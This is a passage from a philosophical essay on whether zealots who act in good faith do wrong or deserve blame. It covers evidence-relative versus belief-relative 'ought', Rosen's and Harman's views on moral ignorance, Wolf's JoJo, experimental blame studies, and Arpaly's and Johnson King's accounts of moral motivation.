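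On this view, the inquisitor's act would be hard to justify even if he were right that burning one person would save the town. The town would benefit at the heretic's expense, so its gain would count for little. Yet Nye allows that a vastly greater good could still justify the harm, and the inquisitor would say that saving a thousand souls from endless torment is such a good. To conclude that the burning is wrong, we must hold either that he is mistaken about the souls or that the limit on harming one person to benefit others is stricter than Nye's.

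Neither side in the dispute about double effect holds that a good intention is enough to justify a harmful act. Thomson and Scanlon think intention bears only indirectly on whether an act is permissible, so a good one can't justify the act. Defenders of the traditional doctrine think intention matters, but they also require the act to meet other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. She intends only to relieve the pain, but she acts wrongly because relieving that pain doesn't justify causing the patient's death.

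### Three senses of "ought"

Beliefs are a more promising place for the zealot to look. Ross's driver at the junction ought to slow down even if the main road is empty, and philosophers now commonly distinguish three senses of "ought":

- **Relative to the facts**, people ought to do what would be best supported by reasons if they knew everything relevant.
- **Relative to the evidence**, they ought to do what is best given how likely the available evidence makes each outcome.
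- **Relative to their beliefs**, they ought to do what is best given how likely they themselves think each outcome is, whether or not they have any grounds for thinking so.

In 1991 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published a case that clearly separates the facts from the evidence. A doctor has to treat a patient with a skin complaint and can choose from three drugs. Drug A is safe and will relieve the condition without quite curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which is which.

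Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, partial relief 70, a complete cure 100, and the patient's death −1,000. If she picks B or C, she has an even chance of each result, so the expected value is

½ × 100 + ½ × (−1,000) = −450.

Drug A is worth a certain 70, and she obviously ought to prescribe it.

If C is in fact the cure, then relative to the facts she ought to have prescribed C. She couldn't know that, but she did know that A was not the best drug, because either B or C was bound to be better. She was still right to prescribe A, even though it was not her best guess about what she ought to do relative to the facts.

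The numbers also show how sure she would have to be before gambling. If *p* is the probability that the drug she picks is the cure, picking it beats drug A only when

100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 70,

which means that *p* must be more than about 0.973. Being fairly confident would not be nearly enough.

To separate beliefs from evidence, suppose that the doctor has a powerful hunch about B, because the label is her favourite colour. She has no evidence, but she is 99 per cent sure. By her own lights B is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, which is more than 70. The three senses of "ought" now give three different answers:

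| What she ought to do relative to | Drug | Result for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | C | Complete cure |
| The evidence | A | Partial relief |
| Her beliefs | B | Death |

### Which sense decides what is permissible?

Markoč sorts philosophers by how they answer this question. G. E. Moore, Thomson and Peter Graham hold that permissibility depends on the facts. Graham can still explain why the doctor should choose drug A, since a conscientious person will sometimes knowingly do something slightly wrong to avoid the risk of doing something terrible. This view is consistent, but it implies that a doctor who chose perfectly did wrong.

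Nye also thinks the facts matter. In his example, someone who has been buying a food called Soylent Green learns that its makers kill children and use their bodies to make it. It would be crazy for her to wish she had never found out, so that she could go on eating it with good intentions. She should be glad to know, because now she can stop. This suggests that something was badly wrong with her buying it even before she had any evidence of that.

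Prichard went to the other extreme, arguing in his 1932 lecture *Duty and Ignorance of Fact* that people's duties depend on what they think about their situation. This fits the driver at the junction, but it also implies, awkwardly, that the doctor with the hunch has a duty to prescribe the drug that kills her patient.

Michael Zimmerman holds that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available to them. On his view, the doctor ought to prescribe A regardless of how she feels about the label, and I think anyone who imagines being the patient would naturally agree.

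Allan Gibbard and Derek Parfit think each sense is useful, and Markoč agrees. He describes a doctor who gives her patients a treatment she has good reason to think will help, but which unexpectedly kills them. She acted permissibly relative to the evidence but impermissibly relative to the facts, and she is not to blame. Once these three points are stated, there may be little left to argue about.

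But the senses are not equally useful to someone deciding what to do. If the doctor with the hunch asks a colleague which drug to prescribe, she is not asking what she already believes. A colleague who knows that C is the cure will tell her so, and one who doesn't will tell her to stick to A. "Whichever you feel sure about" would be as odd an answer as Thomson's pilot received.

### The inquisitor in each sense

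Suppose an inquisitor burns a woman for heresy because he is certain that this will save a thousand townspeople from damnation, but it saves nobody. Relative to the facts, he ought not to have done it, since she died in agony for nothing.

It is harder to show that the zealot has too little evidence, because he can appeal to the stakes. On the scale used in the doctor's case, the woman's death counts as a loss of 1,000. If saving the town from endless torment would be worth a trillion, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving it is worth a million, so he may think he needs hardly any evidence.

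This reasoning leaves out the chance that burning the woman will endanger souls instead of saving them. She may be right about God. She may be wrong but would have repented at sixty had he let her live. Watching her burn may turn the townspeople against the Church. The stakes are therefore enormous on both sides, and he has no good evidence about which are larger. Learned men agreed with him, but none of them could check what became of people's souls after a burning. He does have excellent evidence that fire hurts. Relative to the evidence, then, he ought to have left her alone.

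The inquisitor is certain that the burning will save the town, so he may be doing what he ought to do relative to that belief. This is the only sense of "ought" in which he could be acting as he should, and whether he is depends on a moral question. Parfit's definition of the belief-relative sense counts only a person's beliefs about the facts, so the inquisitor still acts wrongly if it is wrong to burn one person to save a thousand others. To guarantee that he acts rightly relative to his beliefs, we must also count his moral beliefs.

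### Do false moral beliefs count in the same way?

We have good reason to treat the two kinds of belief differently. The doctor has a standard, the patient's health, but doesn't know which drug meets it, so she needs a sense of "ought" that takes account of her ignorance. Her beliefs about the drugs help her apply the standard. If her beliefs about what matters could change the standard itself, a doctor who thought that patients with skin complaints deserved to die would be right to look for the poison.

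Markoč gives the example of a conscientious Nazi who believes that killing Jews is his moral duty. People who hold that conscience is always decisive would have to say that he acts rightly. According to Markoč, Philippa Foot shares Aquinas's more limited view that a mistaken conscience cannot make an act right but can make one wrong.

It is doubtful even that a false moral belief can make a permissible act wrong. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he will go to hell for it, and few readers think he does anything wrong. Markoč also mentions Catholics who use contraception while believing it is forbidden. They may be hypocrites, but their belief doesn't obviously make the contraception impermissible. If a false moral belief can't make a permissible act wrong, it is hard to see why it could make a wrong act permissible.

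Zimmerman is more lenient about moral mistakes because he counts evidence about values as well as evidence about facts. For example, people can reasonably be unsure how much an animal's death matters, and he thinks that what they ought to do depends partly on their evidence. Sincerity alone still does not change what is permissible. The Nazi can see that his victims plead for their children and fear death as his own neighbours would, and his confidence does not cancel that evidence.

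The hard case for Zimmerman is someone whose teachers all said that heretics must burn, and who has had little chance to learn better. If their testimony counts as evidence about morality, and there is enough of it, he may have to say that this person acts permissibly in burning a heretic. It seems better to say that the burning is wrong, because the victim's claim not to be burned doesn't depend on what the killer was taught, and that the killer's upbringing may be an excuse.

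## Is a person who does wrong in good faith to blame?

Someone who grew up believing that heretics must burn may have an excuse for burning one, even though the act is wrong. The most familiar excuse of this kind is ignorance of the facts. Gideon Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) gives the example of Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. If he was watching for signs but missed the boundary, he is trespassing but not to blame. Rosen, an American philosopher, thinks moral ignorance can excuse people in the same way. If he is right, many zealots are not to blame for what they do.

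### The argument from ignorance

Michael Zimmerman published a version of the argument in 1997, and Rosen developed his own in 2003 and 2004. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out Rosen's version in ten steps. In a shorter form, the argument goes like this:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
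2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from some earlier wrong for which they are to blame, such as failing to check something they ought to have checked.
3. They did that earlier wrong either knowingly or out of ignorance.
4. If they did it out of ignorance, steps 1 and 2 apply to it as well, and we have to look further back.
5. So they are to blame only if we eventually reach a wrong that they did knowingly.
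6. Many people who act on false moral views did not acquire those views through any such wrong.
7. So many of them are not to blame.

People do wrong "knowingly" here if they believe at the time that they ought to be doing something else. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will.

The second step depends on a view about belief. Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that Rosen thinks beliefs simply happen to people, so we can blame them only for how they manage their opinions, such as whether they ask questions, take notes and stop to think. Rosen doesn't demand that they do everything possible. For example, Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office before his walk, but nobody expects that of walkers.

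Rosen gives the example of a doctor who orders the wrong type of blood for a patient because she forgot to check the chart. She wasn't thinking about the chart, so she did not knowingly do wrong. If she knew she was forgetful and decided not to ask a colleague to remind her, she may be to blame for that decision, and therefore for the transfusion. If she had never forgotten a chart before, Rosen would excuse her.

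In 2004 Rosen argued that we can never be confident that anyone is to blame for anything, because we can never tell whether someone really acted against their own judgement. FitzPatrick replies that we often can tell. For example, he knows perfectly well while eating his third helping of ice cream in a week that he shouldn't be eating it. People often feel guilty as they act, and sometimes they admit it afterwards.

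This is a good answer to the sweeping conclusion, but it doesn't answer step 6, because zealots feel no guilt. Even secrecy is weak evidence of a bad conscience. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who falsified data. Poehlman told a court that this had come to seem right to him because the people in his laboratory depended on his grants for their salaries. He hid what he was doing, but perhaps only because he knew that others would disapprove.

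### The slaveholder and the sect

Rosen's best-known example is an ancient slaveholder, described in his notes of 1999 as a Sumerian lord who buys and sells people captured in war or unable to pay their debts, and separates families when it suits him. Everyone around him agrees that it is bad to be a slave, just as it is bad to be ill, but it has never occurred to anyone that it is wrong to own one. Rosen has no doubt that the lord acts wrongly. But the lord may have been as thoughtful as anyone could reasonably expect, and it would have taken "a moral genius" to see what was wrong with a practice that everybody accepted. Rosen concludes that we can condemn slavery and regret that history produced it, but should not blame the lord for owning slaves.

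The argument does not depend on examples from the distant past. Suppose Joel grows up in a sect in an isolated valley. His parents and teachers tell him that people who leave will lure others to damnation, and that killing a deserter is a painful duty. When he is fifteen, a letter arrives from an aunt who left. He burns it unread because he believes reading such letters is a sin. At twenty, he sets fire to her house while she is asleep inside.

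Joel knows that he is killing his aunt, but he doesn't know that it is wrong. By step 1, he is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. The letter was his one chance to learn better, and he threw it away, but he thought that was right too, because the same teachers had taught him so when he was small. However far back we look, we find a boy doing what he thinks he should, so Rosen would have to excuse him. Older theologians would have asked whether his ignorance was invincible. Bayle's children, whose town taught them to kill everyone in the next town, are in much the same position as Joel.

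The argument gives a strange result if we change one detail. Suppose Joel thought he ought to hear his aunt's side, but burned the letter because he was afraid of getting into trouble. He then knowingly did wrong, and his ignorance resulted from it, so on this argument he may be to blame for the killing. It is reasonable to blame this Joel a little more, but it is harder to believe that what he thought about a letter at fifteen could make the whole difference between a murderer and an innocent man.

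### Arrogance and wilful ignorance

FitzPatrick rejects the idea that people who do wrong in ignorance are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some earlier point. He asks instead what we could reasonably have expected them to do about their ignorance, given their abilities and opportunities. If they could have corrected it but did not because they were arrogant, lazy, dogmatic or contemptuous, they are to blame for it, even if they never noticed these faults.

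His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter sincerely believes that ruining poor families is just vigorous business. For years he has lived in the same town as the Baileys, who disagree and could have told him why, but he dismisses such arguments as socialist. He would never buy shares solely on the advice of a firm with an interest in selling them, so he knows that opinions need testing, but he doesn't apply this to his moral opinions.

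Rosen could reply that arrogance is a kind of ignorance. An arrogant man believes that the other side is not worth hearing, and nobody has time to hear every side of everything. Harman thinks the two philosophers are at a standoff. But the comparison with shares seems to support FitzPatrick, because it shows that Potter had the relevant knowledge and needed only to use it. The same is true of Kotzebue's killer, Karl Sand, who had spent years at universities, where argument is routine.

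Joel is much less to blame by FitzPatrick's test, since he had few opportunities and had learned to fear them. FitzPatrick mostly sets aside ignorance shared by a whole culture, and he allows that slavery may have been a hard question in Aristotle's circumstances. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* argues that vices can make ignorance culpable even when everyone shares it, as with ancient slaveholders and the sexists of the 1950s. That may be true of a community that has grown complacent, but it is less convincing about Joel, who thinks incuriosity is a virtue because all the adults he trusts have praised him for it.

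Under this test, people who think hard and still reach a terrible conclusion also escape blame, and a careful inquisitor could be one of them. FitzPatrick assumes that this rarely happens except over difficult questions, but Harman calls his picture of moral learning "wholly implausible". She describes a businessman who is bothered when his brother criticises his ruthless practices. He discusses the criticism at length with his brother and others, then decides that economic progress always has casualties. He reaches the wrong conclusion without being lazy or closed-minded, and Harman thinks plenty of real people do the same.

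In 1994 Michele Moody-Adams, another American philosopher, argued less charitably that people who share their culture's false moral beliefs often do not want to know better. Aquinas called ignorance "affected" when someone chooses it as an excuse to keep sinning. Slaveholders had an obvious reason to avoid thinking about slavery, since they lived off it. Some people in the ancient world did object to slavery, and Aristotle argues against them in his *Politics*.

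Rosen can accept part of this. As FitzPatrick points out, someone who deliberately stays ignorant usually knows that he ought to find out the truth, so he knowingly does wrong. Cases in which people avoid the truth without realising it are harder. Harman finds it persuasive that we can blame these people too, though she expects Rosen to answer that a belief formed this way is still something that happened to them.

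But having a motive for ignorance does not show that someone could have overcome it. FitzPatrick cites Paul Benson, who argues that slavery hid much of the evidence from aristocrats like Aristotle, because they rarely saw what slaves could do when free to think and speak. Moody-Adams's explanation also fits some zealots better than others. An official who takes over the houses of the people he denounces has good reason not to ask whether they are guilty, whereas Sand gave up everything he had. Joel's motive, if he has one, is not wanting to find out that his parents are wrong, and it would be harsh to blame a child much for that.

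### Harman's view that moral ignorance is no excuse

Harman's own, more radical reply is that people who act on false moral beliefs are often to blame even if they formed those beliefs carefully, honestly and without any wish to avoid the truth. Her examples include a man from a Mafia family who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money, and someone who kills an abortion doctor in the sincere belief that this is his duty. On her view, people are morally obliged to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do, not just to look for them.

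She argues for this partly by looking again at cases like Ed's. In her version, Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. Anne is blameless because nothing in her mind could be a reason to blame her. She doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, or even that she is taking a risk. The slaveholder, by contrast, knows that he is enslaving people. Anne's case shows that people have an excuse if they don't know the facts that make their act wrong, but not that they have one if they know those facts and fail to see that the act is wrong.

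This is a serious problem for Rosen, because the first step of his argument gets most of its appeal from cases like Anne's and Ed's. He needs another reason to think that moral ignorance works the same way. He could say that it is unfair to blame people for failing to act on a reason they could not see, whatever kept them from seeing it. Harman would answer that the slaveholder did see the reason, since he could hear the children crying when he sold their mother, but gave it no weight.

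Harman also points out that uncertainty is no excuse. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that the white powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway, she doesn't know what it is, but she is still to blame. Likewise, a zealot who kills while unsure whether he may cannot plead that he didn't know it was wrong. Kant used his rule of caution to condemn the inquisitor for a similar reason, though he blamed him for failing to make certain, while Harman would blame the doubter for going ahead.

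Harman's explanation of blame draws on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's idea that people are to blame when they act from too little concern for what matters morally. Harman extends this to beliefs, arguing that a slaveholder who cared enough about the people he owned would not believe that he may own them. She accepts that he was unlucky to grow up where he did. But she says his bad luck was to become a morally bad person in some respects, and that this doesn't make him any less bad.

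However, Harman allows an exception that could excuse quite a few zealots. If someone blamelessly holds a false belief about the facts and draws a false moral conclusion from it, the conclusion need not show a lack of concern. Joel believes that his aunt will drag dozens of people into endless torment. If that is a belief about the facts, and he is not to blame for it, he may care about people as much as anyone does. If he also thinks that her suffering in the fire doesn't count because she is a deserter, Harman can blame him for that. Most sects probably teach both beliefs, and even Joel would find it hard to say which one led him to set the fire.

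Harman acknowledges that she has proposed her view as an alternative to Rosen's but has not proved it. Its main support is that most people blame the killers in her examples. The main drawback is that it implies people can be to blame even when they made no mistake that anyone could have warned them about.

### JoJo

Susan Wolf proposed a different excuse in 1987, using the example of JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. JoJo goes everywhere with his father, admires him and grows up to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, death or torture on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this kind of person, he sincerely answers yes.

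Wolf thinks it "dubious at best" that JoJo is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. She takes this idea from the legal test for insanity and calls such people insane in a limited, moral sense. She thinks some Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists were not fully responsible either, for the same reason. She does not excuse JoJo simply because he had no control over his upbringing, since nobody controls their upbringing, including people who turn out well.

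Wolf's excuse for wrongdoers depends on what they can understand now, whereas Rosen's depends on what they did in the past, so the two can disagree. Suppose a young man knowingly avoids every argument against his cause until he can no longer see the point of any of them. Rosen would blame him for what he does next, since he knowingly made himself ignorant. Wolf's condition seems to excuse him if he really can no longer see that his acts are wrong, though she could still blame him for the choices that left him unable to see this.

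It is hard to show that someone like JoJo cannot know better. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, object that not knowing something is different from being unable to know it. A man who has never heard a word of Finnish doesn't know Finnish, but he could learn it. Similarly, JoJo may never have met anyone who treated other people decently. People leave sects and violent movements and come to regret what they did, so at least some of them were able to know better all along. That makes Wolf's excuse hard to apply to zealots, since we often find out only afterwards whether they could have changed.

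### What an excuse leaves in place

Even if Rosen or Wolf is right about Joel, setting fire to the house was still wrong. People need an excuse only for a wrong act, and his aunt had a claim not to be killed, whatever he learned as a child.

For the same reason, she may defend herself. If she wakes up and sees him with the match, she may knock him down, whatever his upbringing. Rosen describes Gus, who punches an old woman on the subway after somebody has drugged him against his will. Gus is not to blame, but the woman may still defend herself. Some philosophers think that victims should accept slightly more risk before killing a blameless attacker, though hardly anyone thinks they must let him go ahead. Other people may step in too, and the authorities may lock Joel up if he is likely to do it again.

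An excuse affects how people should feel about Joel afterwards. Rosen imagines Smith, an American father in 1952, who saves money to send his sons to college but not his daughters, because everyone he respects thinks this is how families work. Rosen thinks Smith treated his daughters wrongly but is not to blame, and that they therefore have a moral duty to forgive him.

That seems too demanding. The daughters lost an education, and they can reasonably be angry about it for years without being mistaken about what Smith knew. Rosen says that it would be unseemly for Smith to do anything but apologise and make amends if he can. If Smith shrugged and said that he had acted in good faith, he would give them a new reason to resent him, and he could not plead ignorance for that.

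### How ordinary people judge

Both sides appeal to what people ordinarily think about blame, and psychologists have tested some of this. The best-known experiments concern mistakes about facts. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) gave online volunteers short stories about people who might harm someone. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether she wanted to burn his hand, whether she thought the heat would reach it, and whether it did. One group of 160 people rated how wrong her behaviour was and another 160 rated how much blame she deserved, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

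For wrongness, Jenny's belief mattered most. Across all the stories, what people believed accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the ratings, what they wanted for 21 per cent, and what happened for only 3 per cent. For blame, belief accounted for 50 per cent, desire for 13 per cent and outcome for 22 per cent. In further experiments, ratings of permissibility followed the pattern for wrongness, while ratings of punishment, like those of blame, also depended on the outcome.

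Cushman's volunteers were readier to give Jenny a little blame for an accidental burn than to call her behaviour wrong. This is almost the reverse of what philosophers would expect. Rosen says that an innocent mistake removes the blame and leaves the act wrong. The volunteers may have taken "wrong" as a question about Jenny's decision. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research that points to another explanation, that people who hear about a bad outcome often infer that somebody was careless. But outcomes still affect ratings, especially of punishment, even when researchers account for perceived carelessness.

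Societies differ in how much an innocent mistake excuses a person. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, put similar stories to 322 people in ten societies. Two were Western, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. The other eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners. The stories were about hitting someone, poisoning a well, stealing a bag and eating a forbidden food. In some versions, the person acted on purpose or had a motive for the act. In others, the person acted by accident, such as by picking up the wrong bag, or had strong reasons not to do it.

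Overall, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the person acted on purpose or with a motive. They were about twenty times as high for theft, seven for poisoning and only one and a half for the forbidden food. The effect was largest in the two Western societies. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji. However, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge some things by acts and outcomes alone, so it would be a mistake to divide the world into people who care about intentions and people who don't.

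Jenny and the man with the wrong bag presumably agree that burning hands and stealing are bad and only misjudged what they were doing, so none of these results is about zealots. Faraci and Shoemaker tested mistaken values instead. In their first study, three groups of 30 American students each read a different version of JoJo's story. *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) describes a second study, in which two groups of 84 read about Tom, a white man who believes he has a moral duty to humiliate people who are not white, and who spits on a black man who has fallen in the street. Everyone rated how much blame JoJo or Tom deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete).

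| Story | Average blame |
|---|---|
| JoJo, with no mention of his upbringing | 5.8 |
| JoJo, raised by his father in isolation | 4.77 |
| JoJo, raised the same way, then a year abroad among decent leaders | 4.93 |
| Tom, who learned to respect everyone and later became a racist | 6.68 |
| Tom, who learned racism on an isolated island | 5.4 |

A bad upbringing lowered the blame, but not by much. Nobody in the first study thought that the isolated JoJo deserved no blame, although Wolf had expected readers to doubt that he was responsible. Shoemaker (Oxford University Press, 2015) said that he and Faraci had run such tests several times and always found the same thing. These results don't fit Rosen's view that blameless moral ignorance is a complete excuse, or Harman's view if she thinks it makes no difference at all.

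Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people blame someone less the harder it would have been for him to see the truth. This would also explain why another group gave the island Tom more praise than the other Tom (5.40 against 4.28) when he ignored his racist beliefs and helped the man up. JoJo's year abroad is harder to explain, because it should have made the truth easier for him to see but made no significant difference. The groups may have been too small to detect one. The comparison between the two Toms is also imperfect, because the Tom who knew better had also rejected what he had learned, and people may have blamed him for that.

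Tom is also closer to a zealot than JoJo is, because he acts out of what he thinks is duty, while JoJo tortures people on a whim. But neither is trying to help anyone. An experiment closer to Joel's case would describe someone who kills because he sincerely wants to save other people, and would vary what he could have known.

The volunteers were also judging strangers in invented stories. Kupfer and colleagues describe research suggesting that people are less even-handed when they take sides. In one American study, when strong political partisans learned that a person had acted by accident or for a good reason, they reduced their blame less for an opponent than for an ally. In another study, people attributed their own side's aggression to love of the group and the other side's to hatred. Someone who readily excuses a zealot for meaning well may therefore be doing so because they share his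 cause.

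## Is wanting to do right always a good motive?

People who condemn what a zealot did often still say that he meant well. They may mean that he cared about something that really matters, such as other people's suffering. They may also mean that he wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be. In philosophy, concern for morality *de re* is caring about the things that make acts right, and concern for morality *de dicto* is wanting to do right as such.

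Most good people both want to do right and care about others, and these motives lead to the same acts as long as their moral beliefs are true. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly separates the two motives by imagining two women, Diana and Deirdre, who have always behaved well. A clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something they have rightly refused to do until now. Diana wants to do right, so she starts doing it. Deirdre cares about the people it would hurt, so she still refuses, and says that if this is wrong, she doesn't want to be right. Joel, whose sect taught him that killing deserters was a duty, reacted to his teachers much as Diana does.

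### Finn, Himmler and Edwards

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, asks what happens when people with terrible moral principles feel sympathy for those their principles would harm. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to hurt someone, as distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they get close to free territory, Huck starts to feel guilty because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He is shocked when Jim says that he will steal his own children if their owner won't sell them. Huck sets off in a canoe to report him, while Jim calls after him that he is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck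 tries to tell them the truth, cannot do it, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for being weak. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons are for turning Jim in, and that he protects Jim only because of a feeling.

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, also had principles, and they required mass murder. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*, he confirmed the genocide of Europe's Jews in a speech to senior SS officers in Posen (now Poznań, Poland) on 4 October 1943. He said most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together. In the translation published as *Himmler's Posen speech*, he says that they had endured this, with some exceptions due to human weakness, and that "to have remained decent, that has made us tough". Bennett takes this to mean that SS men should keep their ordinary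 sympathies and kill anyway. Himmler's doctor reported that he called the killing a great burden. Bennett thinks his stomach cramps came from the conflict between his sympathies and his bad principles, but Himmler still acted on those principles.

Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century preacher and philosopher in New England, seems to have had no such conflict. He taught that everyone deserves to suffer in hell for ever, though God spares some. He argued that any offence against God is infinitely bad because God is infinitely excellent, so eternal torment is a fair punishment because it is "no more than infinite". He also taught that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer and be happier for it, feeling no pity because they will know that God feels none. Bennett considers these principles even worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tortured nobody.

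Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies. Huck cannot imagine changing his principles, so he decides to give up on morality and do whatever "come handiest at the time". The poet Wilfred Owen changed his after seeing men die in the First World War. He had been an enthusiastic soldier, but he came to regard the old saying that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country as a lie.

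But Bennett does not give his sympathies a "blank cheque". A mother may have to act against her sympathy and hand her sick, screaming child to a doctor. He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, despite ghastly incidents that might have turned a sympathetic soldier into a pacifist. Principles also help people behave decently when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone. Bennett offers no rule for deciding when sympathy should win, and there probably isn't one.

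A zealot can easily evade Bennett's test. Himmler's speech encouraged an SS man who felt pity at the edge of a mass grave to treat that pity as a weakness to overcome, when it was evidence that his orders were wrong.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that Bennett also misread Himmler. Earlier in the speech, Himmler said that SS men must be honest, decent and loyal "to members of our blood and to no one else", as The History Place's *Audio Excerpts from the speech given by Heinrich Himmler* translates it. He called his victims human animals and said it was a crime to worry about them. He had already discussed his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before he murdered anyone. Holton concludes there is no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for his victims. If he felt none, he was more like Edwards than Huck, though his remark about weakness suggests that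 some of his men did have pity to overcome. Sympathy can correct a principle only if it extends to the people the principle harms, and Himmler and Edwards both taught that those people should get none.

### Arpaly on acting for the right reasons

If Huck acted on a mere feeling, it is unclear why he deserves any credit. In an earlier article, also called *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly argues that he had a good reason without knowing it. On her view, people deserve praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't know that these are moral reasons. The more deeply they care about those reasons, the more praise they deserve. Living with Jim on the raft, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. If that is why he can't turn Jim in, he acts for a good moral reason while believing that he is doing wrong.

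Arpaly contrasts him with Ron, an imaginary Jewish extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. Ron would like to kill Tamara, but she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing, so he leaves her alone. He does right because he wants to do right, but he deserves no praise, since Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her.

Depth of concern matters too. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he called weakness of will and suppressed fairly easily. Arpaly imagines him giving in when he is tired and letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he did this for the same reason as Huck, he would deserve hardly any praise, because his concern was so shallow that it could move him to act only when he was exhausted.

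By this standard, a zealot gets no credit for believing his cause is moral. If he kills people because of their race, he acts on a reason opposed to morality. If he kills them for something innocent in itself, such as making his country prosperous, he shows indifference to their lives. But Arpaly allows for mixed cases. In Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, a naive young man, Hans Miklas, joins the Nazi party partly out of hatred and frustration and partly because he wants social justice and an end to corruption. When the Nazis take power and make injustice and corruption worse, he denounces them in public, knowing it will destroy him. This suggests he had cared about justice all along, and Arpaly thinks part of his motive was good.

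James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't deserve praise, because Huck doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against Montmarquet. Holton thinks Huck is less sure of his principles than Arpaly supposes. When Twain read the episode aloud on a lecture tour, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Arpaly replies that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. But Holton also thinks clear cases of the kind she describes are rare in real life. He argues that sympathy for someone usually makes us believe we ought not to hurt them, much as seeing a chair makes us believe it is there. If he is right, a zealot who pities his victims probably has some idea that he is doing wrong.

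### Is it a fetish to want to do right?

In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith criticised people like Diana more sharply. He thought that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and families, and he called caring about these things only because it is right to do so "a fetish or moral vice". *Trying to Act Rightly* (Johnson King, 2018) quotes this passage and disputes it. Smith linked his complaint to Bernard Williams's famous example of a man who sees his wife drowning and saves her, but only after reflecting that it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams said this man had "one thought too many". A zealot who is unmoved by screams but acts as soon as someone mentions his duty seems to be a clear case of the fetish Smith described.

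Johnson King thinks the desire to do right looks much better in someone who faces a hard decision and wishes she knew what the right thing was. In her example, Maryam is chairing a debate at a philosophy conference and wants to treat everyone as she should. After much thought, she decides to give junior scholars priority and to stop people from battering the speaker with questions. Mario chairs another session in exactly the same way, but only because he already happens to care about these things. If Smith were right, Mario's motives would be praiseworthy and Maryam's would not. That is hard to believe, since Maryam worked out what mattered by conscientious effort.

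Wanting to do right can lead people astray when their moral beliefs are false, but Johnson King points out that caring about justice can too, so this is not a special problem with wanting to do right. Suppose some parents want a just punishment for a child who has drawn on the walls, and wrongly believe that smacking is just. If they deserve some credit for trying to be just, then parents who smack a child because they think it is right deserve some credit too.

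She therefore judges people's motives, beliefs and acts separately. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), an interview about her later book, she calls this "The Partial Credit Approach" and says that people don't have to be perfect to be praiseworthy. She would apply it even to a Goebbels who sincerely tried to do right and concluded that he had to persecute Jews. He would be to blame for his acts and beliefs, and might be utterly despicable overall, but she is inclined to praise him for trying to do right. She considers him at least slightly better than a Goebbels who knew it was wrong and didn't care. She doubts that many real perpetrators were this sincere, because people also use moral language to manipulate others or to ease their own consciences.

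Arpaly replies that we cannot give this kind of credit to the sincere Nazi without taking it away from Huck. Her argument, slightly shortened, is as follows:

1. If a motive makes people praiseworthy when they do right, it makes them blameless when an honest mistake leads them to do wrong.
2. People who want to do right sometimes do wrong because of an honest mistake about morality.
3. So if wanting to do right makes people praiseworthy, an honest belief that an act is right removes the blame for it.
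4. If believing that an act is right removes the blame, believing that it is wrong removes the praise.
5. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong.
6. So if wanting to do right makes people praiseworthy, Huck deserves no praise for helping Jim.

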